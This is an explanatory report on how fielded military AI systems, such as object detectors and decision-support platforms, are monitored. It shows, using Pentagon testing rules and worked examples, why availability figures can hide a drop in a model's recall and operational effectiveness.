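# Availability and operational effectiveness in the monitoring of fielded military AI systems

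## Fielded military AI systems and who checks them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in images, combine battlefield data for commanders, shoot down incoming missiles, and search and draft text. A fielded system is one that military units use for such work, as opposed to one still in development or test. Before fielding, testers measure how well the system does its task, and officials use the results to decide whether to release it. After fielding, the easiest thing to record is how many hours the system worked and how many it was out of order. Operational availability is the share of time in which a system counts as able to perform an assigned mission. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its required missions in realistic conditions. Good availability does not imply good effectiveness, because an AI system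 can run without a fault while its answers get worse.

Programmers write a conventional system's decision logic by hand, whereas an AI-enabled system derives its logic from patterns in training data. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for testing AI and autonomous systems under operational conditions, draws this contrast. When a model is shown a scene unlike anything in its training data, it usually still returns an answer, which may be wrong. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

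### What the systems are for

Object detection models go through drone video or satellite images and draw a box around whatever they classify as a vehicle, an aircraft or a building, so that analysts need not watch every hour of footage. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, is the best-known American effort. Its route into service was unusual. The National Academies committee gave it as an example of AI that the Air Force added to a major programme, its network for processing intelligence, when that network was already in the field.

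Decision-support platforms combine many sources of data on one screen and help staff plan and act on them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes the Maven Smart System as a tactical platform that fuses sensor data for real-time object detection, but it is now used for much more. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport) now uses it, and it helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery now get it in minutes, with target detections already marked. The Pentagon is extending the platform to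 force readiness, supply chains and budgets. Because Maven covers so many tasks, the platform's uptime does not show how well its object detector works.

Air defence is automated because a missile can arrive before a crew has time to deliberate. A radar tracks an object, and software classifies it, ranks the threat and recommends an engagement or carries one out. The US Army's Patriot missile battery and the Navy's Phalanx gun both have modes in which the computer can complete an engagement while the crew supervises. Much of the logic in older air defence systems is hand-written rather than learned. The manual still applies to those that count as autonomous, which the Department of Defense defines as having the authority to make decisions without human intervention.

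Language models summarise reports, answer questions about documents and write drafts. The Pentagon's main portal for them, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO opened it to all military, civilian and contract staff, and it is certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. On classified networks, language models do the same kind of work with intelligence reports and operational plans. A failure in this work can be hard to spot, since a summary that omits the decisive sentence reads as smoothly as one that includes it. As issued in December 2024, the manual for operational testing excludes generative AI, including language models, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

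### From test to field

An American military system normally goes through two kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its technical specification and its contract. The Department of Defense published its advice on developmental testing for AI in a separate handbook, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Operational testing checks whether ordinary military users can accomplish a mission with the system, under conditions as close to combat as testers can manage. In the traditional Air Force sequence, as the National Academies committee described it, a system that fails the developmental test returns to the designers, and one that fails the operational test returns to developmental testing.

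The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the rules for the operational stage. Early assessments are meant to identify risks while the design can still change. The main test, initial operational test and evaluation, comes before full-rate production or, for software, before full deployment. It requires trained operators, realistic threats and an end-to-end trial that includes the other systems the new one depends on. The contractor's staff may take part only to the extent that they would in a real deployment.

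For AI, the choice of test data matters as much as the choice of test range. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second and check the finished model on a third. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers must also hold an independent dataset that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three. It should resemble the expected operations but include examples from outside the range of the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change. Even so, a score on that dataset measures performance only in conditions that someone thought to include.

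A system is fielded after it passes testing. The service declares initial operational capability when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. It declares full operational capability, often years later, when the system can perform all its intended missions and the unit can maintain it. From then on the system is in sustainment, a long period of repairs, updates and support. For aircraft, full capability traditionally marked the end of development and testing. The National Academies committee judged that this approach had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI, because a model needs continuous monitoring and retraining as conditions change. In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The manual and the guidebook both came out after that finding.

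Operational testing can resume in sustainment. The Department of Defense instruction provides for follow-on tests when a system has changed, its performance has visibly degraded, or it faces a new environment, mission or threat. For AI, it calls for a more dynamic schedule. It also makes exceptions, including for programmes on the urgent route and the "middle tier" route, a faster path for fielding new equipment.

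### Who does what

The program manager is the official accountable for developing, producing and sustaining the system. The manager budgets for the tests, sets up the joint test team and keeps the list of known deficiencies. The manager and the testers must also agree in advance on trigger criteria, the conditions that require a fielded system to be evaluated again. For AI, the Department of Defense manual also requires the manager to give testers access to the training data and to plan how to keep the model current as missions change. Program managers work under pressure to deliver. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle" as he announced an overhaul of the offices above them.

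An operational test agency plans and runs operational tests and reports on the results. Each military department has its own, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The agency answers to the chief of the service, not to the program manager whose system it is testing.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a small Pentagon office that oversees operational testing across the services. The director puts selected programmes on an oversight list, approves their test plans before testing may start, analyses the data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

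That office has shrunk since May 2025, when Hegseth directed it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute. The Government Accountability Office reviewed the order's effects for Congress in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the auditors' figures. Hegseth cut the authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, although staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, and in February 2026 it included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. The auditors warned that weapons are more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but they did not report a confirmed case. Military Times'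 *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office also moved its annual reports, including those that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card.

On 14 August 2025, the Deputy Secretary of Defense put the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO, 2025). The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the department's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official of the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office move faster. On 13 November 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence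 Office* (2026), which drew on the official release. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* confirms that only the name changed and that existing programmes and partnerships continue.

Under the 2024 rules, the AI office issues guidance and methods for testing and helps build shared tools, but the rules do not make it responsible for approving individual systems. It also houses the program director of the Maven Smart System, so it advises on how to test military AI while being responsible for one of the largest examples. The under secretary above it also oversees developmental testing. The service test agencies and DOT&E are therefore the checkers furthest removed from the people who build and promote these systems, so the cuts at DOT&E matter more for AI than one would judge from the staff numbers alone.

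The last group is the using unit, the soldiers, sailors or analysts who work with the system. Users have seats on the joint test team, and testers must find out whether operators can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. But the instruction and the manual both list responsibilities by office, and neither has an entry for the using unit, so neither assigns monitoring to the people best placed to notice that a system has stopped helping.

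### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe most of what matters about a detector. Suppose ten trucks appear in a stretch of drone video and the detector reports twelve. Eight reports are of real trucks (hits) and four are of rocks or shadows (false alarms). The detector fails to report two trucks (misses).

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. With 8 hits out of 10 trucks, recall is 0.80. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real. With 8 hits out of 12 reports, precision is about 0.67. The Department of Defense manual prescribes these calculations.

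Raising a detector's recall usually lowers its precision. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each possible object and report only those above a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector might find nine of ten trucks but raise nine false alarms, for a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.50. The better setting depends on the task. A unit guarding a road may accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, while one choosing targets for a strike has strong reasons to want precision.

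Accuracy, the percentage of all answers that are correct, can mislead when targets are rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a truck, a detector that never reports a truck is 99% accurate even though it misses all 10, which is a recall of zero.

Recall is also much harder to check in the field than precision. To work out the precision in the first case, an analyst opens the twelve reports and counts the real trucks. But there are no reports of the two missed trucks, so finding them requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what was there. Somebody has to watch the whole video, or another source has to show that the trucks passed.

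### An invented example

In this invented example, a drone unit runs a vehicle detector on its video. Testers measured the detector over semi-desert, where it had a recall of 0.85, meaning it found 85% of vehicles, and officials approved it at that level. The unit then moves to snowy ground, where the detector's true recall is 0.65. Out of every 100 vehicles that pass under the camera while the detector is working, it now misses 35 instead of 15.

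The detector's uptime over the snow is 95 hours out of every 100, the same as it was over the semi-desert. The software still starts, reads each frame and draws its boxes. A technician would find nothing to repair, so the maintenance record contains no new downing event, the kind of entry that moves a system from "up" to "down" in the availability count. The detector is degraded but available, meaning that it counts as up although its performance has fallen below the approved level.

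Nobody in the unit knows the figure of 0.65. The operators see fewer boxes on the screen, but they would also see fewer on a quiet road. Checking the boxes may not reveal the problem, since a detector can miss a third of the vehicles and still be right about nearly all of those it reports. Under the instruction, a new operational environment is grounds for follow-on testing, but someone has to recognise that the move calls for a test. The unit knows it has moved, but the program manager is responsible for the trigger criteria, and the testers belong to a third organisation.

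The detector runs for 95 hours in every 100, but the uptime log cannot show whether the unit still gets what was approved.

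## What it means for a system to be available

The figure of 95 hours in every 100 comes from dividing the hours a system was up by the total hours. A 30-day month has 720 hours. If a system is down for 36 of them, it is up for 684, and 684/720 = 0.95. The result depends on which hours count as down, and engineers use several definitions of availability that differ on that point.

### Four kinds of availability

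Inherent availability counts only the time technicians spend repairing faults as downtime. Its formula is MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR), where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. *MIL-T-62531(AT)*, a military vehicle specification, uses this formula and leaves out time spent waiting for supplies. The result describes the design under ideal support, with a technician and the right part always available.

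Achieved availability also counts scheduled maintenance, such as inspections, but still leaves out time spent waiting. Its formula is MTBM / (MTBM + M), where MTBM is the mean time between maintenance of any kind and M is the average time the maintenance takes.

Operational availability also counts time spent waiting for parts, specialists or paperwork. Its formula is MTBM / (MTBM + MDT), where MDT is the mean downtime from all these causes. In *Availability*, a NASA summary of the definitions, Adams (2016) notes that inherent availability is the easiest of the three for designers to determine, and operational availability is the hardest because it depends on resources outside their control.

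Suppose the 36 hours in the example consisted of four repairs (8 hours in total), two scheduled services (4 hours) and waiting for parts (24 hours). There are then three different availability figures for the same month.

| Measure | Downtime counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 8 hours of repairs | 171 / (171 + 2) | 0.988 |
| Achieved | 12 hours of repairs and services | 114 / (114 + 2) | 0.983 |
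| Operational | All 36 hours | 114 / (114 + 6) | 0.950 |

A manufacturer could truthfully quote an availability of 0.99 for a system that its users experience as 0.95. The gap is often wider, because waiting normally accounts for most downtime, according to Pryor's *Methodology for Estimation of Operational Availability as Applied to Military Systems*. Waiting is also the hardest part of downtime to measure before fielding. Delays during a test may be unrealistically short because the contractor has stockpiled parts, or unrealistically long because the parts don't exist yet. Testers therefore often estimate operational availability from a model, and the true figure can be known only after units have the system.

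Materiel availability describes a whole fleet. The Department of Defense's *Reliability, Availability, Maintainability, and Cost Rationale Report Manual* (2009) defines it as the number of operational items divided by the total population, which includes items away for major overhaul. If a service owns 50 drones and 40 of them work, its materiel availability is 0.80. This figure does not show which units have the working drones, so one unit may have a full set while another has none.

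Even a correct availability figure doesn't show how the downtime was distributed. A month with one 36-hour outage and a month with 72 half-hour outages both have an availability of 0.95, though the single long outage could leave a unit without the system for an entire battle. Expected availability also depends on the length of the period. Carter's *Operational Availability Estimation, Modeling, and Analysis* gives the example of a system that runs for an average of 75 hours between outages and takes 18.75 hours to restore. Its long-run availability is 0.80, but over a 50-hour deployment that begins with the system working, the expected availability is about 0.86.

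High availability also does not guarantee an uninterrupted mission. The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), from the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), includes an example of a system that fails 20 times in 500 operating hours, or once every 25 hours. The probability of completing a 10-hour mission without a failure is e^(−10/25), or 0.67. If each failure took only 15 minutes to fix, the system's availability would be 25/25.25, or 0.99, but failures would still interrupt about a third of its 10-hour missions.

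Some hours fit neither category well. Pryor gives the example of a bulldozer on a trailer, which cannot work in transit but has not broken down. He argues that counting the journey as downtime would make a reliable machine look unreliable. Navy testers exclude some such hours from the calculation as "neutral time", including time when a system cannot operate because another system it depends on is unavailable. Under that rule, a vehicle detector's availability does not drop when a drone's data link fails and the detector receives no video, even though the analysts get nothing from it.

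Despite these gaps, a unit has good reason to care about availability. OPTEVFOR's commanders tell their testers that a weapon that always hits its target does not support the mission if the crew can rarely fire it. Similarly, if vehicles pass evenly around the clock, a detector with a recall of 0.95 that works half the time finds fewer than 48 of every 100, while one with a recall of 0.85 that works 95% of the time finds about 81. Availability is also usually the main evidence the Navy uses to judge operational suitability, the degree to which a system can be put and kept in field use.

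### How the Pentagon reports availability

The Department of Defense's *Sustainment Health Metrics in Support of Materiel Availability* (DoD Instruction 3110.05, 2024) sets the rules for reporting the availability of major American weapons in service. Its three main metrics are materiel availability and operational availability, which the services update every month, and the maintenance cost of each day of availability, which they update every quarter.

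The instruction calculates materiel availability and operational availability in the same way, but for different groups of equipment. Materiel availability covers the whole active inventory, including items for training, testing, backup and war reserve, while operational availability covers only the items assigned to operational missions. The instruction illustrates both with an invented vehicle, the M123A. The active inventory averages 691 vehicles, which provide 226,994 of a possible 252,215 vehicle-days in a year, for a materiel availability of 0.900. The 600 vehicles assigned to operational missions provide 200,000 of a possible 219,000 days, for an operational availability of 0.913. Maintaining these 600 costs $150 million, or $750 per available day.

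Each service sets its own targets and reviews them at least once a year. If a weapon's six-month average falls 25 percent or more below target, the service must find and address the main causes. The instruction applies that test to aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles, and it gives no threshold for stand-alone software. An AI system inside an aircraft may affect the aircraft's figures, but these rules do not clearly cover a decision-support platform on a headquarters network.

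None of the three metrics measures how well a weapon does its job. The instruction also warns against confusing availability with unit readiness, which depends on personnel and training as well.

Behind each monthly figure is a status that a unit assigns to each item. Under the Department of Defense instruction, an item is mission capable if it can perform an identified mission and not mission capable if it cannot. The instruction also refers to fully and partially mission capable items without defining them. For aircraft and drones, the definitions are in the Department of the Air Force's *Equipment Inventory, Status and Utilization Reporting* (2023):

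- Fully mission capable: the aircraft can perform all its assigned missions.
- Partially mission capable: it can perform at least one assigned mission, but not all of them.
- Not mission capable: it can perform none of them.

Units determine an aircraft's status from a standard table, the minimum essential subsystems list, which shows which subsystems must work for which missions. In the Air Force's sample list for the F-15 fighter, both missions require landing gear, so an F-15 with broken landing gear is not mission capable. Neither mission requires the autopilot, which appears only on the longer list of equipment for full performance, so an F-15 with a broken autopilot is partially mission capable.

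The rules also cover subsystems that work less well than they should. The aircraft remains fully mission capable if it can still achieve full mission performance, but becomes partially mission capable if the subsystem can support only some of the missions. An officer who knew that a drone's vehicle detector was finding only 65% of vehicles could use this rule if the detector was on the drone's list.

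Yet the drone's availability would probably stay the same. The instruction divides lost time into four types: maintenance by the unit, waiting for supplies, work at a depot, and a remainder for items in transit or otherwise unaccounted for. Time spent partially mission capable is not among them, so it counts as available time. A drone that can carry out only one of its five missions therefore adds as much to the monthly figure as a drone that can carry out all five.

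### When the clock starts

Under the instruction, downtime for unscheduled repairs begins when someone discovers the malfunction or when the mission ends, whichever is later. Suppose that a drone's camera fails two hours into a 20-hour flight. Even if the crew notices at once, downtime begins only after landing, so the record shows none for the 18 hours the drone flew without a working camera.

The time of discovery matters more for faults that nobody notices immediately. The Department of the Air Force tells Space Force units to record outages of their communications equipment from the time of discovery and not to backdate them, unless the outage is classified. Units also leave out interruptions shorter than five minutes, unless a command decides otherwise. These rules are sensible for a radio link because its users normally know within minutes that it has failed.

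Rules that count downtime from the discovery of a problem would work badly for the detector over snow. Suppose its performance falls below the approved level for the last 240 hours of a 720-hour month. An analyst discovers the problem 12 hours before the end of the month, and the unit switches the detector off. The log then shows 708 hours of uptime, or 98% availability, although the detector performed at its approved level for only 480 hours, or 67% of the month.

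### A broken part, a crash and a missed truck

The 2009 Department of Defense manual says that operational availability shows how often systems are "operationally capable of performing an assigned mission". Read literally, this would require a system meant to find trucks to find enough of them. But the calculation uses only the times when the system went down and came back up. In one of Carter's examples, a system has four outages totaling 20 hours in a 100-hour period, so its availability is 0.80 regardless of how well it worked during the other 80 hours.

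A system's measured availability depends on which problems testers count as downtime. The Navy's handbook gives the clearest account of how they decide. Testers look for an operational mission failure, which is a hardware failure or software fault that prevents the system from performing an essential function. A scoring board reviews each candidate, and if the board confirms it, the time from the failure until the repair counts as downtime.

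The first of three example problems with the vehicle detector is a hardware failure. Its processor burns out, so the detector can no longer find vehicles, and downtime accumulates until a technician installs a new processor.

The Navy defines a software fault as any interruption of operation that is not directly due to hardware, so a crash that stops an essential function counts even if an operator fixes it by restarting the software. The handbook's sample table of mission failures includes an electro-optical and infrared sensor that needed only a power cycle, a repair that took two minutes.

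Finally, the detector's recall drops over snow, and it misses vehicles for weeks. The availability record includes even a two-minute restart, but it omits these misses because the system kept running without a hardware failure or software fault.

A missile example in the handbook shows that this distinction is deliberate. If the missile's navigation software freezes and it falls into the sea, testers record a software fault. If the missile falls into the sea because a programmer mistakenly wrote the guidance code to assume a ballistic path after ten seconds, testers record a failure of effectiveness, because the missile "operated as designed". OPTEVFOR generally assigns a problem to effectiveness when the system has everything it needs and is operating as designed, and to suitability when it is not.

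A learned model fits awkwardly into this scheme. No one designed the detector to miss trucks in snow, but it broke no written rule when it did. It applied the patterns from its training data exactly as it did over semi-desert, so its misses are not counted as failures. The Navy's reliability rules also exclude the snow case because they do not count failures that occur outside the environment for which a system was designed. Testers may still report such a failure as a deficiency if the mission requires the system to work there.

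There is a good argument for keeping the categories apart, because a single count of "failures" would not show a program manager whether a technician needs to replace a processor or someone needs to retrain or replace a model that performs poorly in snow. The split does little harm during a Navy test, because the same team also evaluates effectiveness and would report the missed trucks in that evaluation. In the field, however, the monthly availability reports continue after the test team's evaluation of effectiveness has ended.

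The categories are not always clear-cut, even for conventional equipment. Some Navy requirements documents define mission failure narrowly, for example by counting a recurring fault only the first time it happens, which can produce a favourable figure. Testers therefore keep a second count without those restrictions and base their evaluation on it.

### Could availability include performance?

One could object that the problem here is bad records, not availability itself. Adams defines availability as the probability that an item "will perform its intended function", and he describes an available system as one that operates satisfactorily. A detector that misses a third of the vehicles is not operating satisfactorily, so on this view it was unavailable over the snow and the unit failed to log it.

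This reading of the definition is right, but the word "satisfactorily" has no practical effect until someone sets a limit, measures performance against it and changes the system's status when performance falls below it. Pryor treats an item as either operable or inoperable. That is a reasonable simplification for an engine, but a detector's recall can take any value from 0 to 1, and the detector does not visibly change when its recall drops from 0.81 to 0.79.

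The Air Force already comes close to a performance-based status in one area, the ground equipment that carries nuclear command messages, where its sample table lists functions instead of parts. A site is fully mission capable if it can transmit and receive on all its assigned channels, partially mission capable if transmission or reception is poor on some of them, and not mission capable if it cannot transmit or receive on them at all. This works because operators can easily notice a failed radio call, whereas nothing on the screen shows them that the detector has missed a truck.

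Civil aviation goes further and includes performance in its definition of availability. An aircraft descending towards a runway in cloud can use satellite navigation only if the position is good enough for that approach. Aviation authorities set limits on the position's accuracy and integrity. Integrity is how much the crew can trust the position, and it includes a prompt warning when they should not use it.

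The aircraft's receiver cannot measure its true error, so it continually calculates a protection level, a distance that the error is extremely unlikely to exceed without a warning. The service counts as unavailable if the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the approach.

For one type of approach, which takes the aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot must see the runway, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. If the protection level is 25 metres, the service is available. If some satellites then move into a less favourable arrangement and the protection level rises to 40 metres, the service becomes unavailable for that approach, even if nobody has noticed a malfunction. Every satellite is still transmitting, the receiver still shows a position, and the actual error may be only 2 metres. Because availability depends on the task, the service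 may remain available for a less demanding operation with a wider limit.

This definition addresses the objection, and it works because ground truth is constantly available in aviation. Networks of reference stations receive the same satellite signals as the aircraft. Engineers know exactly where each station is, so they can measure errors in the signals directly. The network broadcasts corrections and limits on the remaining errors, and the receiver uses them to calculate its protection level.

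To do the same for the vehicle detector, officials would first have to set a minimum recall for each mission, say 0.80 for watching a road. The unit would then need something like reference stations. It could drive its own vehicles through the area at known times and count how many the detector found, or have analysts watch a random sample of the video in full.

The unit would also need enough examples. If the detector finds 13 of 20 known vehicles, the measured recall is 0.65, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.85, which does not rule out a true recall of 0.80. If it finds 65 of 100, the interval narrows to about 0.55 to 0.74, and the unit can be fairly sure that the detector's recall is below the 0.80 limit. But the weather may have changed again by the time the unit has collected 100 examples, whereas a navigation receiver updates its protection level continuously.

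The detector's own confidence scores cannot replace a protection level, because they come from the same model whose reliability is in doubt. Aviation engineers can put reliable bounds on navigation errors because they understand the main causes, such as satellite clocks and the atmosphere, and have measured them for decades. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting how many trucks a detector will miss in a kind of snow it has never encountered.

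The unit could avoid the need for continuous ground truth with a cruder rule that counts the detector as down whenever it operates outside the conditions in which testers approved it. If those conditions excluded snow and the unit spent 240 hours of a 720-hour month over it, availability could be no higher than 480/720, or 0.67, and the low figure would prompt someone to ask why. But the rule would miss a decline in performance within approved conditions, for instance after an enemy adopted better camouflage.

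Counting degraded performance as downtime would classify a detector as "down" even if it still finds 65 vehicles in every 100, which may be far better than nothing for analysts who have no time to watch the video themselves. A commander deciding whether to keep the detector switched on would learn more from separate figures, 0.95 for uptime and 0.65 for recall, than from a single availability of 0.67.

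## What operational effectiveness means

Operational effectiveness describes the unit that uses the detector, while an uptime of 0.95 and a recall of 0.65 describe the detector itself. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines effectiveness in its glossary as how well a unit that has the system can carry out and support its missions in contested, congested and constrained environments. Testers must give equal consideration to survivability and lethality where they apply.

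For the vehicle detector, the unit includes the analysts who check the boxes and the patrol that acts on their reports. If the analysts ignore correct alerts, the unit is ineffective no matter how good the detector is.

A contested environment is one in which an enemy tries to detect, disrupt, deceive or destroy friendly capabilities. Against the detector, an enemy might use camouflage and decoys or jam the drone's data link. A congested environment is crowded, for instance with many radio signals on the same frequencies. In a constrained environment, regulations limit the airspace or frequencies that the unit may use. Recall measured on a quiet range with no opponent is therefore weak evidence of effectiveness. The instruction also lists terrain, vegetation and climate as relevant conditions, so the evaluation should include snow if the unit expects to work over it.

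Survivability is how well a system and its users can survive an attack, including a cyberattack, and resume the mission. Lethality is how well an offensive capability can destroy or degrade a target. Lethality hardly applies to a detector that only alerts analysts, but it would apply to a weapon that used the detector's reports.

Effectiveness also depends on supporting systems. A failed data link may not reduce the detector's availability, but the unit cannot watch the road until the link is restored.

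Availability is only one of fifteen considerations that the glossary lists for operational suitability, which concerns putting a system into field use and keeping it there. Others include reliability, safety, training, documentation, the number of people the system needs and how easily they can use it. The glossary does not weight the considerations or set a minimum for either suitability or effectiveness. Both are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the missions that officials require.

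### Two separate judgements

Effectiveness and suitability are defined separately, so a system can pass on one and fail on the other. The table shows the four combinations for a unit that uses the vehicle detector to watch a road.

| | Suitable | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The detector runs 95 hours in 100 over semi-desert, and the unit stops enough vehicles. | The unit stops enough vehicles, but the detector needs more technicians than the unit can spare for long. |
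| Not effective | The detector runs 95 hours in 100 over snow and is easy to maintain, but the unit misses too many vehicles. | The detector crashes often over snow and misses too many vehicles when it works. |

An availability report cannot distinguish the two cells on the left, because the detector runs for the same number of hours in both.

A recent example close to the top right cell is the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, a pod that Navy aircraft carry to jam enemy radars. FlightGlobal quotes the Pentagon test office's fiscal 2025 finding that the pod did as well as its predecessor, and sometimes better, against threats on open-air ranges. The office still called it "not suitable", mainly because of its reliability. A year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*, the office could not reach a firm conclusion on effectiveness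 or suitability. The favourable 2025 finding only compares the pod with an older jammer, so it is weaker than a formal verdict that units can carry out their missions with the new one.

The two judgements are separate but not fully independent. A system that breaks down often enough will prevent its unit from completing missions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives poor reliability as one reason the office judged some systems less than fully effective.

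That year the office reached a verdict on the effectiveness of 11 systems and the suitability of 13.

| Verdict in fiscal 2025 | Effectiveness | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Partially | 4 | 2 |
| No | 3 | 8 |

In 2025, DOT&E found 36% of the systems it assessed effective and 23% suitable, compared with 53% and 48% over the previous nine years. However, the 2025 shares come from very few systems, and the office was overseeing far fewer programmes by then. The totals also do not show how often the two verdicts differed for the same system.

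### The F-35 in fiscal 2025

The F-35 fighter shows how the evidence for the two judgements can differ. The programme planned three iterations of software version 30R08, intended as the last for aircraft with an older set of computers, but needed at least thirteen. In February 2024, the operational testers stopped testing because of critical deficiencies and poor stability. They resumed on a limited scale that October, but dedicated operational testing began only in September 2025, the last month of the fiscal year. During that fiscal year, the testers wrote 17 deficiency reports, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

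DOT&E concluded that it could not assess the effectiveness of the 30R08 software version, because testers had not tested it enough in realistic missions. It did find that the suitability of the F-35 fleet as a whole still fell short of the services' expectations and the programme's requirements.

The difference in scope probably also explains why availability could be measured but effectiveness could not. Squadrons produce maintenance records whenever they fly. To judge effectiveness, testers need the right software, instrumented aircraft and realistic threats in the same place at the same time. Poor availability made that harder, because the programme has to plan and pay for twelve test aircraft to have eight ready for most missions.

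The F-35's reliability figures, part of the evidence on its suitability, understate how often pilots have to reset unstable mission systems in flight. The maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all. DOT&E warns that the resets could have severe consequences in combat, and it recommended that the replacement maintenance system record them automatically.

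A fielded AI system's software can log every hour of uptime at almost no cost, but someone has to organise and pay for each trial that tests whether the unit achieves its mission.

### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

A measure of performance, such as recall on a test set, describes how well a system does its technical task. A measure of effectiveness describes how far the unit achieves its objective. For the unit watching the road, this could be the share of vehicles it finds in time to act.

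Measures of performance fit naturally with developmental testing, and measures of effectiveness with operational testing.

A detector's performance can stay the same while its effectiveness falls. Suppose, for example, that 20 vehicles an hour use a road. With a recall of 0.85, the detector finds 17 of them and also raises 5 false alarms. One analyst checks all 22 reports and tells a patrol about the real vehicles. Each check takes two minutes, so the analyst can do 30 an hour, enough to keep up. If the reports arrive fairly evenly, the patrol hears about 17 of the 20 vehicles in time, and the measure of effectiveness is 0.85.

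Traffic then doubles to 40 vehicles an hour. The detector works as before, so it finds 34 vehicles and raises 10 false alarms. But the analyst can check only 30 of the 44 reports before the other vehicles leave the area. If those 30 are a typical mix, about 23 are real vehicles. The patrol therefore learns of about 23 of the 40 vehicles in time, and the measure of effectiveness falls to 0.58. Recall is still 0.85, precision is still 0.77, and the detector is still up for 95 hours in every 100.

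Whether the unit has failed depends on how its mission is worded. The patrol now hears about 23 vehicles an hour, up from 17. That is an improvement if its orders are to stop as many vehicles as it can, but a serious failure if they are to let no more than a fifth of the traffic through.

Recall on a test set can also stay the same while recall in the field falls. If engineers rerun the detector on its original semi-desert test images while the unit is flying over snow, they will get a recall of 0.85 again, because neither the model nor the images have changed.

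A drop in performance does not always harm the mission. Suppose each vehicle passes under the camera three times. If the misses are independent, a detector with a recall of 0.65 on each pass finds 1 − 0.35³, or about 96%, of the vehicles at least once. That is only slightly worse than the 99.7% found with a recall of 0.85. Independence is doubtful, though, since snow that hides a truck on the first pass will probably hide it on the second.

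The DOT&E report describes how RevX, the billing component of the military's electronic health record, worked for parts of the billing job but not for the whole. In tests in fiscal 2023, front desk staff could register patients and medical coders could assign codes to their visits. But the staff did not capture some details that billing requires, and other staff had to correct the claims by hand. DOT&E judged RevX partially effective for the basic tasks and not effective for end-to-end billing. It also judged RevX not suitable because of poor usability and training, but did not evaluate its availability. The programme office has since addressed several of the findings.

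### The 1965 model

Engineers have long tried to combine availability and performance in one number. In September 1963, the US Air Force set up the Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government experts, to find a common method. Its *Final Summary Report* (1965) describes a then-recent requirements document that set separate probabilities and performance limits with no obvious relation between them. When the committee combined them, it found that a system that worked less than 4 times in 100 would have been acceptable. Requirements that look tolerable one at a time can easily have this effect. If five independent steps each succeed 52% of the time, all five will succeed only about 4% of the time.

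The committee defined system effectiveness as a measure of how far a system can be expected to achieve specific mission requirements. It treated effectiveness as a function of three attributes:

- Availability (A) is the condition of the system at the start of a mission, when the call for the mission comes at a random time.
- Dependability (D) is its condition during the mission, given its condition at the start.
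- Capability (C) is the result of the mission, given the system's condition during it.

In the simplest case, the system either works or does not, and it achieves nothing if it fails at any point in the mission. Effectiveness is then the product of availability, dependability and capability, E = A·D·C.

The vehicle detector has an availability of 0.95. In the earlier example of a 720-hour month, it ran for 684 hours and needed four repairs, or one for every 171 hours of running. The probability that it gets through an 18-hour mission without a failure is therefore e^(−18/171), so D = 0.90. If C is its recall over semi-desert, then:

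E = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

Over snow, C falls to 0.65:

E = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.65 ≈ 0.56

The detector's contribution to the mission has fallen by almost a quarter, while A has not changed. Better maintenance could not make up the loss, because even if the detector never broke down, E over snow could not exceed 0.65, which is below the original 0.73.

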